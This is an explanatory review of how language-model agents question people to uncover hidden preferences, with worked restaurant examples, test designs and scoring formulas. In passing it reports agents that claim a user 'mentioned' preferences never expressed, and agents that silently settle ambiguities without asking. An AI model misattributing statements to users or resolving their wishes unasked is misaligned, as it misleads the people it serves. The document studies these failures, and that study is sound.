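# Eliciting Hidden Preferences Through Dialogue: How Well Language-Model Agents Find Out and Summarise What Others Want

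## What it means to elicit a hidden preference

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants so that somebody else can decide well on their behalf. A good estate agent does it over the first few viewings. Economists use surveys and choices between priced options, and recommender systems ask new customers to rate a handful of films. Language models have made it practical to use software that holds an open conversation, choosing its own questions and working from the person's answers. In an early demonstration, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned each person for five minutes about one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 then predicted how that person would judge new cases. The conversations improved its predictions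 in all three subjects, though for email addresses only one of the three styles of questioning gave a statistically reliable gain.

The elicitation agent is the program that asks questions, and the respondent is the person it asks. A hidden preference is one the respondent has but has not told the agent.

Suppose Mara wants an agent to choose a restaurant for this evening. If she divided 100 points among the things she cares about, price would get 50, distance 30, quiet 15 and cuisine 5. The agent doesn't know these numbers. It first asks, "What sort of place would you like?" Mara says, "Anywhere nice", which rules out almost nothing. The agent then asks, "If you could have only one of these, would it be a low bill, a short walk, a quiet room or a favourite cuisine?" She says, "A low bill", and the agent learns that price matters most to her.

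The better question worked because it offered her named alternatives, including price. A question can also be too narrow. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes conversations about where to eat in Mumbai with a respondent who avoids spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, restaurant style and then dietary restrictions, so it got its answer on the third question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked about cuisine, the regions of India, the dishes of Maharashtra and festivals, and reached dietary restrictions only on the fifth. Each follow-up was a sensible response to the last answer, but together they led away from what mattered. These are single conversations with small, older models, but the problem is a general one.

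### Ask, interpret, record, act

The agent asks a question, interprets the answer, adds the result to a preference profile (a record of what one respondent wants) and acts on the profile. After each answer, it can either ask another question or act on the profile. Each of the four steps can fail separately.

The simplest failure at the asking step is not to ask. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave the questions to three deep research agents, which search at length and then write a long answer: DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. Most often, the agents answered as though nothing were missing. When they did notice a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Removing the scope of the question (its dates, places or populations) or blurring its technical terms lowered the scores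 substantially. Removing only the user's preferences lowered them less, often not by a statistically significant amount. However, those preferences concerned the criteria and format of a research answer, whereas a choice of restaurant depends almost entirely on preferences.

Interpreting people's words means turning them into something the agent can calculate with. Mara might say that she is being careful with money but doesn't want to travel across town, and the agent has to decide how many pounds a shorter walk is worth to her. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models do this consistently. They gave each model a written description of someone's wishes and asked for the most that person would pay for each of two flights, apartments or hotel rooms. Separately, they asked how much one option's price would have to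 change for the person to find the two offers equally good. After an adjustment for listed prices, both methods should give the same difference in value. Across 48 such comparisons per model, the methods disagreed by more than sampling noise in 41 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for GPT-5.5, 37 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 42 for Llama 3.3 70B, 31 for GPT-OSS 120B and 20 for Qwen 3.6 27B. In six of Claude Opus 4.8's comparisons, the two methods favoured opposite options. No real person took part, so we can't tell which method was closer to the truth, and people are inconsistent about prices too. But an agent that picks Mara's restaurant this way may pick a different one if its designer rephrases the internal question.

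Recording fails when the agent hears a preference but does not keep track of it. Tsaknakis and colleagues sorted the errors made by GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into types. In the two most frequent types, the model uncovered a preference but neglected or contradicted it later in the same conversation, or acknowledged it in the final answer but applied it only in part.

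At the last step the agent must choose using its profile, which may not contain enough information to settle the choice. Suppose the agent has recorded only Mara's ranking: price, then distance, quiet and cuisine. One restaurant is cheap but far away, loud and the wrong cuisine, while another is expensive but close, quiet and serves what she likes. The ranking isn't enough to determine which she would prefer. On her actual weights the two tie, at 50 points each. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, put comparisons of this form to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B. All four almost always favoured the bundle that contained the top-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20. Few responses flagged this as an assumption. The right response was that the ranking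 leaves the question open, so an agent that can still question the respondent has reason to ask again.

### Who the respondent is

Mara is the user the agent serves. She benefits when the agent understands her, so it can assume her answers are honest, though sometimes careless or incomplete.

The agent also needs to know what her friends want, because the evening depends on their coming, but they did not hire it and their wishes may clash with hers. *GroupTravelBench*, a test of group travel planning by Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), contains 650 trips with an average of 4.2 people who have private wishes. In 77.4% of the trips, at least two of those wishes conflict. The agent may ask someone to compromise. If that person agrees, the test treats their preferences as changed, and the agent has to notice this from an ordinary chat reply. Cheng and colleagues therefore keep separate records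 of what each person originally wanted, what the agent believes they want and what they have since agreed to accept. Their agent works for the whole group, which makes its task easier than dealing with outsiders, but it still needs each person's consent.

Now suppose the agent tries to get a group discount. The restaurant's manager knows the lowest price the restaurant would take and would lose money by revealing it. If the agent asks directly, the manager will probably evade the question or lie, so the agent has to infer the price from offers and refusals. Mara now has a reason to hide the most she would pay, because a manager who knew it would have no reason to charge her less.

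### Unstated, implied and unformed preferences

Some preferences, like Mara's four weights, are fully formed but unsaid, and one well-chosen question can bring out such a preference. People leave a lot unsaid at first. Wen and colleagues collected 203 pairs of first and final queries from three junior researchers who had rephrased a question after seeing an answer. In 176 pairs, the final query contained information that the first had lacked, and in a third of those, the missing information included a preference. It isn't clear from the logs whether the researchers already knew this information or discovered it by reading the first answer.

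Other preferences show up in behaviour. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) separates explicit preferences, which users specify directly, from implicit ones, which a system infers from what users do. An agent with access to Mara's past bookings might see that she always eats somewhere cheap, so it doesn't need to ask. But such evidence is often ambiguous. If the cheap places were also nearby, the agent couldn't tell whether she chose them for price or distance. Words and behaviour can also conflict. One participant in the 2023 GPT-4 experiment by Li and colleagues wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. Economists call the two kinds of evidence stated and revealed preferences, and neither is always more reliable.

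An agent cannot infer a preference from past behaviour that never depended on it. For example, an agent that has only booked hotels for someone cannot know which aeroplane seat they like. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use this case to show why deciding whether to ask is harder than it looks. Suppose the question burdens the user by 0.15 in effort and lost privacy, and the answer improves each later flight booking by 0.05. The benefit to one booking does not justify the question, but over four bookings the answer is worth 0.20. Agents can also ask too much: in the paper's simulated web tasks, asking about every unknown preference left users worse off than asking nothing, once the burden of the questions was counted.

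Preferences that do not exist yet are even harder to elicit. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes someone who wants a personal essay with "a unique tone" but cannot say what kind. A first draft feels too emotional and a second too distant, and only after several more turns does the writer realise that the essay should be personally revealing but emotionally restrained. Asking directly could not have revealed this preference, because the writer had not yet formed it. When Kim and colleagues instructed two small models to help simulated respondents discover what they wanted, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mostly asked questions that the respondents could not answer, and its discovery score on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. These results partly follow from a rule in the simulation that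 people cannot name a wish they have not yet discovered.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, looked for the same thing in people. They asked 25 participants about ten features of a sweater, such as price, neckline and material. Participants could answer, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. None answered all ten directly. Participants then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Any written preference counted, so the figures show that people became able to answer, but not that their answers would last.

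Unformed preferences also raise a conceptual problem, because the agent may help to create what it records. Mara, for example, might start to care about quiet only because the agent described two noisy dining rooms. Kim and colleagues assume that the disposition already exists and that the assistant can only bring it out, but they acknowledge that real users may start with no direction at all, which would give the assistant more influence. Li and colleagues looked for such influence by comparing people whom GPT-4 had questioned with people who had only written a description of their preferences. The two groups judged the test cases similarly. But the questioning lasted only five minutes and was about email addresses or news articles, and a longer conversation about something people feel less sure of might have a different result.

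### How researchers test it

Researchers can't directly observe a real person's preferences to check an agent's conclusions, so in most tests they write the true profile themselves, for instance Mara's 50, 30, 15 and 5. They instruct a second language model, called the simulated respondent, to answer as a person with that profile. The agent under test talks with the respondent for a limited number of turns, then makes a recommendation or writes down the profile it has inferred. The researchers score this output against the true profile.

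A score from the conversation is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers add two runs for comparison. In the no-question baseline, the agent acts without asking anything, which shows how well it does with common sense alone. In the oracle condition, the agent receives the true preference profile at the start. If it still does badly, it has trouble acting on preferences. If it does well with the profile but badly after a conversation, the problem is in how it asked about, interpreted or recorded the preferences.

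*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) ran all three conditions with 21 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The preferences concerned how the model should explain its answer to an exam-style question, for example with how much jargon, and each had a weight. Scores were scaled so that the baseline was 0 and the oracle condition was 100. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task, the score was negative, meaning that the model served the respondent worse after the conversation than a generic answer would have. The models could ask up to five questions but asked only about one and a half on average. The share of correct answers fell from 65.2% in the baseline to 61.8% in the oracle condition, where the models had the full profile, perhaps because tailoring the answer to the person interfered with solving the problem.

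The gap can be much wider when preferences are unformed. In a simulated shopping test by Saracay and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given every preference. When it had to talk to the simulated shopper first, the shopper ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached 57.0% when direct questions could reveal every preference, but only 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations to bring them out.

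Researchers also differ in what they give the agent in the oracle condition. In *AdaptArena* (2026), a test of web agents that must work out a user's tastes from earlier tasks, the oracle agent receives only the preference that the current task requires. Another version receives the user's complete profile and still has to find the relevant entry. In Mara's case, the oracle agent would be told "keep it cheap", while the other would get a page listing all her preferences.

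The instructions to the simulated respondent matter as much as the profile. In many tests, the respondent may not volunteer anything, so that each discovery can be credited to the agent. Tsaknakis and colleagues relaxed this rule in a summarising task by letting the respondent comment on drafts, and GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent documents rose from 64% to 100%.

A respondent can also be too agreeable. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a questioning model, trained by reinforcement learning, that opened with "You mentioned" and then named a preference the respondent had never expressed. A person would probably have objected, but the simulated respondent replied that it had no strong preference or that the agent should do whatever it thought best, so the training never exposed the fault. Four of the model's five questions produced no useful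 information, and it never found the preferences in the respondent's profile.

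## What a preference profile contains and how it is scored

After talking to Mara, an agent could record "price 50, distance 30, quiet 15, cuisine 5", "price first, then distance", "avoid expensive places", or a paragraph about her evening. Published tests use all of these forms. The form limits what the agent can do with the profile and which mistakes scoring can reveal.

### Weights, rankings, grades and free text

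Numerical weights carry the most information. Mara's weights show the order of her priorities and that a low bill is worth as much to her as a short walk, a quiet room and her favourite cuisine combined. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each side in a negotiation a table of points for five issues. The points add up to 100 and no two issues get the same number, so there is always one top priority and one correct ranking. This makes scoring easy, but real people can be indifferent between two things, and few could say whether distance is worth 30 points to them or 25.

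A weight shows how much someone cares about spiciness, but not whether they love or hate it. In *PrefDisco*, Li and colleagues therefore store a preferred value alongside each weight. One of their profiles has 23 entries and describes an invented 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi who wants help with a problem about percentages. Visual explanation has a value of 5 and a weight of 0.054, while problem complexity has a value of 2 and a weight of 0.033, so she wants plenty of pictures and cares about that more than about keeping the problem simple. Each profile covers one person and one task because the values can change with the situation. For example, someone studying for a medical exam may want technical terms, but the same person may not want them in a medical emergency.

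Rankings are easier for respondents to give than weights, but they don't record the strength of each preference. They can include ties and can be incomplete. If the agent knows only that Mara ranks price above distance and distance above cuisine, it can infer that she ranks price above cuisine, because a chain of comparisons connects them, but it can't place quiet in the order. Hosseini and colleagues tested whether models can tell when such a chain exists. When no chain connected two items, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet often picked a winner anyway, sometimes by counting how many other items each of the two beat. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and call two items incomparable when a chain did connect them. Adding "not enough information" as a multiple-choice option helped Gemini but led Claude to choose it even when the ranking settled the question. Ordinary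 code can check for a chain quickly and reliably, so a designer who stores partial rankings has little reason to leave this step to the model.

Unlike a ranking of wishes, graded items separate dislike from indifference. The group travel test by Cheng and colleagues has four grades: must, prefer, avoid and reject. An itinerary earns 2 points for including a "must" and 1 for a "prefer", and loses 1 for including an "avoid" and 2 for a "reject". Leaving out a "must" loses no points. The agent has to infer the grade from how people talk, for example that "I'd rather not" is milder than "absolutely not". Four grades are still coarse. If Mara gave both price and distance a "prefer", the profile would not show which she would give up. And because two "prefer" items earn as much as one "must", an itinerary that replaces something the traveller called essential with two milder wishes gets the same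 score.

Free text can include conditions. Mara might accept a longer walk if it isn't raining, and a list of weights would need a separate version for each kind of weather. Conditions matter in *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that operate a simulated phone for its owner. In some tasks, someone who normally takes cheap rides wants a premium one for a special trip, or someone with years of window-seat bookings has recently switched to the aisle. A profile that just records "window seat" would be out of date. Free text is hard to score, though, because two people can describe the same wish in completely different words. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a compromise, in which the agent keeps a list of short statements about what someone wants for breakfast, each with a probability of being true.

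### Recall, precision and exact match

The simplest scores treat the profile as a list:

recall = true preferences recorded / all true preferences

precision = true preferences recorded / all preferences recorded

Suppose the agent lists all four things Mara cares about but adds parking, live music, outdoor seating and a vegetarian menu. Its recall is 4/4, or 100%, and its precision is 4/8, or 50%. The extra items might lead the agent to turn down a cheap restaurant nearby because it has no parking. A test that reports only recall would still give this profile the same mark as a perfect one, so it rewards an agent for listing everything it can think of. The main profile score used by Cheng and colleagues has this weakness because it is recall added up over everyone in the group. A common remedy is the F1 score, which is twice the product of recall and precision, divided by their sum. Here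 it would be 67%.

Exact match scores an entry 1 if it equals the true value and 0 otherwise. Cheng and colleagues use it for single values such as a traveller's budget. If the true limit is 6,800 yuan, an agent that records 6,700 scores 0, the same as one that records 2,000. Exact match is even stricter when applied to a whole profile, because one wrong entry out of twenty makes the score 0.

None of these scores takes account of how much the agent asked. A simple measure of efficiency is the number of distinct true preferences found divided by the number of questions. In Mara's conversation, "What sort of place would you like?" revealed nothing and the next question revealed that price came first, which makes 0.5 preferences per question. The result depends on what counts as a question. Ning and colleagues split messages into separate requests, so asking for the date, the time and the number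 of guests in one message counts as three. They then calculate:

question recall = necessary details the agent asked for / all details that only the user knows

question precision = necessary details the agent asked for / all requests

Precision falls when the agent repeats a request or asks for something it could have found in the user's history. When Ning and colleagues added a step in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to clarify the task before starting, its question recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, but its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, meaning that more than half of its requests were unnecessary. It also completed 53.8% of tasks correctly, up from 39.2%, so the extra questions may be worthwhile if users don't mind them much. Recall and precision measure only what the agent asked, so an agent could get 100% on both and still write down the wrong answers.

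### Scoring a ranking

Top-priority accuracy is the share of profiles in which the agent put the right item first. A random guess would be right 25% of the time with Mara's four items and 20% with five, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of options.

Pairwise agreement uses the whole ranking. A ranking of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which makes six for Mara.

pairwise agreement = pairs in the same order in both rankings / all pairs

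Kendall's tau subtracts the pairs in the opposite order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, two rankings put each pair of items in either the same order or the opposite order, so tau = 2 × pairwise agreement − 1. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and a ranking with half its pairs in the right order scores 0.

Mara's true order is price, distance, quiet, cuisine. Suppose one agent infers ranking A (price, quiet, distance, cuisine) and another infers ranking B (distance, price, quiet, cuisine). Each ranking reverses one of the six pairs, so both have a pairwise agreement of 83% and a tau of 0.67, even though only A has the right top priority.

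Now the agents have to choose between two restaurants, both loud and with the wrong cuisine. One is cheap but distant, worth 50 points to Mara, and the other is near but expensive, worth 30. The agent with ranking A picks the cheap one, while the agent with ranking B picks the near one and loses her 20 points. Ranking A leads to a worse choice in other cases. If two restaurants charged the same and the agent had to choose between a short walk and a quiet room, it would choose quiet and lose 15 points. Tau counts these errors equally, and would do so whether the two swapped items differed by 40 points or by one.

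Rankings with ties need an adjusted version called tau-b. It takes the number of right pairs minus the number of wrong pairs, and divides that by the square root of the number of untied pairs in one ranking times the number in the other. If an agent ranked price first, distance and quiet equal second, and cuisine last, it would have five pairs right, none wrong and one tied, for a tau-b of 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. Ranking distance and quiet as equal would score better than guessing their order wrongly, but worse than guessing it correctly.

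### Distance between weights, limits and confidence

If the agent infers weights, a natural score is the total difference from the true weights:

distance = ½ × the sum of |true weight − inferred weight|

When both sets add up to 100, this distance is the number of points the agent put in the wrong place. Dividing by 100 gives a scale from 0 to 1. Other definitions exist, such as the square root of the summed squared differences, so distances from two papers may not be comparable.

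A smaller distance between inferred and true weights does not guarantee better decisions. An agent that gives price, distance, quiet and cuisine the weights 38, 37, 15 and 10 has misplaced 12 points but ranks them in the right order. Another agent that infers 39, 41, 15 and 5 has misplaced only 11 points, but it ranks distance first and would make the same 20-point mistake as the agent with ranking B. Researchers therefore have good reason to report several scores for the same profile, as Li and colleagues do in *Mind or Message?*.

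In a negotiation, the agent also needs the other person's reservation value, which is the worst deal that person would still accept. The usual score is the absolute error, |true value − estimated value|, which doesn't show whether the estimate was too high or too low. Suppose the restaurant manager would go as low as £24 a head. Estimates of £26 and £22 both have an error of £2, but an agent that estimates £26 may pay £2 too much, while one that estimates £22 may hold out for a price the manager will never accept and lose the booking.

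Researchers can also score an agent's confidence. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. To measure calibration, researchers group statements by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were true, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An agent that has learned nothing can still be perfectly calibrated if it always gives each of four attributes a 25% chance of being the top priority.

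The Brier score does penalise this ignorance. It averages (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. For Mara, an agent that says 25% four times scores 0.19, and one that gives price 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.03. Confidence is useful only if it helps the agent decide when to ask again, but the models in *Mind or Message?* were almost as confident when they had the wrong top priority (0.52 on average) as when they had the right one (0.54).

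### Scoring the decision instead of the profile

Many tests never look at the profile. They score what the agent finally does, on the grounds that Mara cares about her dinner and not about the agent's notes. In PrefDisco, a judge grades the final answer on each attribute from 1 to 5, and the total is the sum of the grades multiplied by their weights. Li and colleagues then place this total between the no-question baseline and the oracle condition:

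normalised score = 100 × (score after conversation − baseline score) / (oracle score − baseline score)

Suppose an agent picks a restaurant worth 45 points to Mara if it asks nothing (the baseline), 65 after a conversation, and 85 if it has her true profile (the oracle condition). Its normalised score is 100 × 20/40, or 50. Another agent, which is bad at using profiles, also starts at 45 but reaches only 50 after a conversation and 55 with the true profile. Its normalised score is 100 × 5/10, also 50, although the restaurant it picks after the conversation is worth 15 points less to Mara. The normalised score measures how much of its own possible improvement each agent achieved, so the raw scores need to appear next to it. It also becomes unstable when the oracle score is barely above the baseline, and if the oracle score is below the baseline, an improvement produces a negative number.

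More seriously, the final decision depends on planning as well as elicitation. In the group travel test, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Max each recorded 31% of the travellers' preferences, but their itineraries scored 7.2 and 9.7 points per traveller, respectively. The two models may have recorded different preferences, but some of the gap probably comes from planning.

Ning and colleagues deal with this by grading the parts of each task separately. Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a reservation, but got only 69.4% of the user-dependent choices right, such as which restaurant and for how many people. It completed 47.7% of tasks without any error, but from that figure alone, readers could not tell whether the agent had trouble using the phone or following the user's wishes. The researchers also read the failed attempts of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B and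 found at least one mistake about the user's wishes in 89% and 84% of them, respectively.

Outcome scores also give credit for lucky guesses. An agent that sends everybody to the cheapest restaurant will please Mara without having learned anything about her. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents scientific requests with missing or contradictory details and has them produce a complete specification. One score counts the cases where the final specification is right, and a second counts only those where the agent also settled every problem with the user. The difference is the share that the agent resolved silently. All the models tested resolved some cases this way. Ning and colleagues instead try to make guessing fail by choosing hidden answers that differ from what the app has already filled in.

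If agents are scored instead by asking simulated respondents how satisfied they are, the scores can depend on how hard each respondent is to please. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) compared four simulated users' in-character ratings of replies with ratings based on a common set of criteria. The in-character rating was lower for 11.0% of replies to one user and 21.5% of replies to another. If two agents served different users, a difference in the agents' ratings could come from the users' temperaments.

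### Language models as judges

Counting matches is easy when the profile has fixed fields. It is harder when the true profile has "quiet" and the agent wrote "somewhere we can hear each other". Most researchers give such cases to a language model, along with the true profile and a list of criteria called a rubric. They check the judge by comparing some of its verdicts with people's. Besides the percentage of agreement, they usually report Cohen's kappa:

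kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Judges do well when the criteria are concrete. On 100 attempts at the phone tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same verdict as a human annotator on 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89). Typical criteria were whether the agent had booked the right restaurant at the right time. Claude Sonnet 5 was also one of the agents under test, and models tend to favour their own text, according to earlier work reviewed in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). This probably made little difference here, since Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the same verdict on 95.9% of criteria.

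They are also good at choosing the better of two replies for a particular person. The judge in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) agreed with the majority of annotators about 90% of the time. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and human raters preferred the same reply in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the worse replies averaged 0.12 from people and 0.39 from the judge. A judge like this can show which agent served Mara better, but it will score a bad result too high.

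Absolute rates also vary by judge. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three judges checked the same 28,402 replies for inappropriate agreement with the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 30.6%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 32.2% and the study's default judge 42.1%, but all three found the problem more often in the same group of replies. A published percentage of "satisfied preferences" may therefore depend as much on the choice of judge as on the agent, so it is safer to compare agents scored by the same judge.

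Running the judge several times does not solve this. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges repeated their own verdict 86% of the time, but different judges agreed only 76% of the time. Averaging over repeated runs did not remove a preference for whichever answer came first. Judges can also agree with each other and still differ from people. On legal reasoning about human rights cases, the judges in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) were consistent with one another, but their scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the judges' rubrics without any human labels increased their agreement with each other but not with people.

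Some choices by the test's designer do help. For judges of long written texts, *RAVEL* (2026) reports that a good reference answer improved agreement with people far more than a rubric did. This is encouraging for tests of elicitation, where the true profile can be the reference, although matching preferences is a different task. Simple verdicts also help. All three judges in *DRBench Pro* (2026) matched human labels better when they could only mark an item as satisfied or not than when they could also mark it as partly satisfied, though fewer options also leave less room to disagree. Even so, a judge may be fooled by surface features. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), GPT-5-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, and most of the disagreements came from leniency or from matching keywords. A judge that matches keywords might give an agent credit for writing "quiet" when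 Mara had said that she didn't need quiet.

Disagreement among people limits how closely any judge can match their ratings. When three annotators rated conversations from the group travel test from 1 to 5, their ratings differed from the median of the three by 0.62 on average. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, differed from the individual annotators by 0.77. The median is the number with the smallest average distance from a set of ratings, so no judge could have done better than 0.62 on these conversations. The judge's 0.77 is a good result, but a judge that gave nearly everything a 4 might also come close if most of the conversations were good. Cheng and colleagues also had the same model review the judge's reasoning, and it gave full marks to 98.4% of the verdicts. That could be because nearly all the verdicts were sound or because the reviewer was too lenient.

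## How an agent decides what to ask next

The simplest approach is to let the language model choose the agent's questions. In 2023, Li and colleagues named this generative active task elicitation (GATE) and divided it into two parts. An elicitation policy generates the next question from the conversation so far, and a predictor uses the conversation to estimate how the person would judge a new case. Their experiment used GPT-4 for both, with different instructions for each.

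Researchers have tried three kinds of question. Some asked the person to label an example, such as by saying whether they would want to read an invented article about fusion cuisine. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" The rest were open-ended, such as what someone does in their free time and why. An open-ended question can bring out something the agent would never have thought to mention, but it can also be vague or tiring to answer.

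The 388 participants either answered GPT-4's questions or specified their preferences in another way, such as writing a paragraph. GPT-4 predicted people's judgements better after asking its own questions than after reading a paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 on a score that also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in all three subjects, although there were too few participants to be sure of the result for stealing bread. Asking people to label examples was the only style that reliably helped with email addresses, perhaps because people don't know their own rules about something so technical until they see an address that breaks one.

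GPT-4 had instructions to ask informative questions, but nothing measured how informative a question would be before GPT-4 asked it. The statistician Dennis Lindley had proposed such a measure, now known as expected information gain, in 1956.

### Expected information gain

The Bayesian method keeps a probability for each possible profile and repeats five steps:

1. List some candidate questions.
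2. For each question, predict how a person with each profile would answer.
3. Calculate how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the profile, on average.
4. Ask the question with the largest reduction.
5. Update the probabilities. Each profile's new probability is proportional to its old one times the chance that a person with that profile would have given the answer.

Entropy measures the uncertainty, in bits:

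H = −(sum over all profiles of p × log₂ p)

It is 0 when one profile is certain and 2 bits when four profiles are equally likely. The value of a question is then:

expected information gain = H(profile) − average H(profile after the answer)

The average gives more weight to more probable answers.

Suppose the agent thinks Mara's top priority is equally likely to be price, distance, quiet or cuisine. It could ask, "Is it price or distance?" Whatever she says, two equally likely possibilities remain. The uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, so the question yields 1 bit. If the agent instead asks, "Is it price?", a yes has a one in four chance and would leave no uncertainty. A no has a three in four chance and would leave three possibilities, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58, or 1.19 bits, so this question yields only 0.81 bits.

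These figures assume that Mara always answers correctly. If she answers the first question wrongly 10% of the time, a yes raises the probabilities of price and distance to 45% each and lowers those of quiet and cuisine to 5% each. This leaves 1.47 bits of uncertainty, so the even split now yields 0.53 bits, less than a reliable answer to "Is it price?"

The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to calculate:

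expected information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, if the profile were known)

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is. The second removes the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew the profile. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) shows why the second term matters, using the example of an agent whose task is to learn someone's taste in films but which asks about ice cream. The agent can't predict the answer, but a complete description of the person's film tastes wouldn't help it do so, which means the two terms cancel and the question reveals nothing about those tastes.

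### Putting language models into the calculation

The calculation needs a list of possible profiles and a prediction of how people would answer. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave part of this work to GPT-4. In their system, OPEN, GPT-4 listed ten features of a news article, such as whether it discusses science, and ranked them by likely importance. A conventional statistical model kept a range of possible weights for each feature. It considered all 990 possible comparisons between two kinds of article with two features each, and picked the one with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 then wrote that comparison as an ordinary question with two sample articles.

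About 40 people tried each version for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs. Predictions were better when the statistical model picked the comparisons than when GPT-4 did. From the same answers, the statistical model also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did, so an explicit record of the weights helped as well. But OPEN could only ask people to choose between two options, while GPT-4's open-ended questions could draw out far more.

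In BED-LLM, the language model writes the possible profiles itself, as paragraphs if necessary, instead of relying on a fixed list of features. For each profile, the model estimates the probability of each answer the respondent has already given. The program discards any profile for which one of these probabilities is below 20% and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes several multiple-choice questions and estimates how someone with each remaining profile would answer them, and the program asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

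Choudhury and colleagues tested this mainly on the game Twenty Questions, with six models including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the success rate was 37.4 percentage points higher than when the model wrote its own questions. When GPT-4o had to guess an animal, its success rate rose from 45% to 93%. It reached only 70% when GPT-4o saw the same candidate questions but picked one by its own judgement. The check mattered more than the calculation, because the success rate was only 25% when the program used GPT-4o's raw guesses about the animal without checking them against earlier answers.

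The test on preferences used 200 profiles of film tastes that OpenAI's o3 wrote from real people's ratings. Simulated respondents with these profiles answered five multiple-choice questions and then scored ten recommended films from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those of models that wrote their own questions, though these models came closer to BED-LLM here than in the game. A version that picked the question with the most unpredictable answer did no better than these models, so the ice cream problem mattered in practice.

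*INFOGATHERER* (2026) changes how the agent represents its uncertainty. Suppose Mara says she doesn't want the evening to be a hassle. She might mean a short walk or a quiet room, and the remark gives no reason to favour either. Ordinary probabilities make the agent divide its belief among the four priorities anyway. Evidential reasoning, or Dempster–Shafer theory, lets it put 60% on "distance or quiet" as a pair and leave 40% uncommitted among all four. If the agent has to act, it divides each portion equally among the priorities it covers, which gives distance and quiet 40% each and price and cuisine 10% each. Until then, it keeps a record of how much it doesn't know. It first asks questions that break up the broad groups, then questions that distinguish between the single candidates that remain.

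The program drew on medical textbooks or legal sources and questioned simulated patients and clients to answer exam questions. With GPT-5 nano, it succeeded in 66.5% of legal cases and 69.3% of medical ones, compared with 61.3% and 67.5% for a version that used ordinary probabilities. With Qwen3 32B, the gains were 6.4 points in legal cases and 3.9 in medical ones. The program also needed slightly fewer turns. These gains may not carry over to preferences, because none of the cases involved them and there is no textbook on what Mara wants from an evening out.

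### Where the calculation goes wrong

Language models often estimate probabilities poorly. When Choudhury and colleagues sampled 200 guesses about a famous person from the same two clues, most named the same few people, such as Vincent van Gogh. GPT-4o-mini suggested Rosa Parks and Angela Davis even after being told that the person was male.

Errors in predicting the respondent's answers cause further problems. Suppose the agent expects Mara to answer "Is it either price or distance?" wrongly 10% of the time, but the wording confuses her and she does so 40% of the time. The question can then yield at most 0.03 bits of information, but the agent will still become 90% sure of whichever pair she seems to have named.

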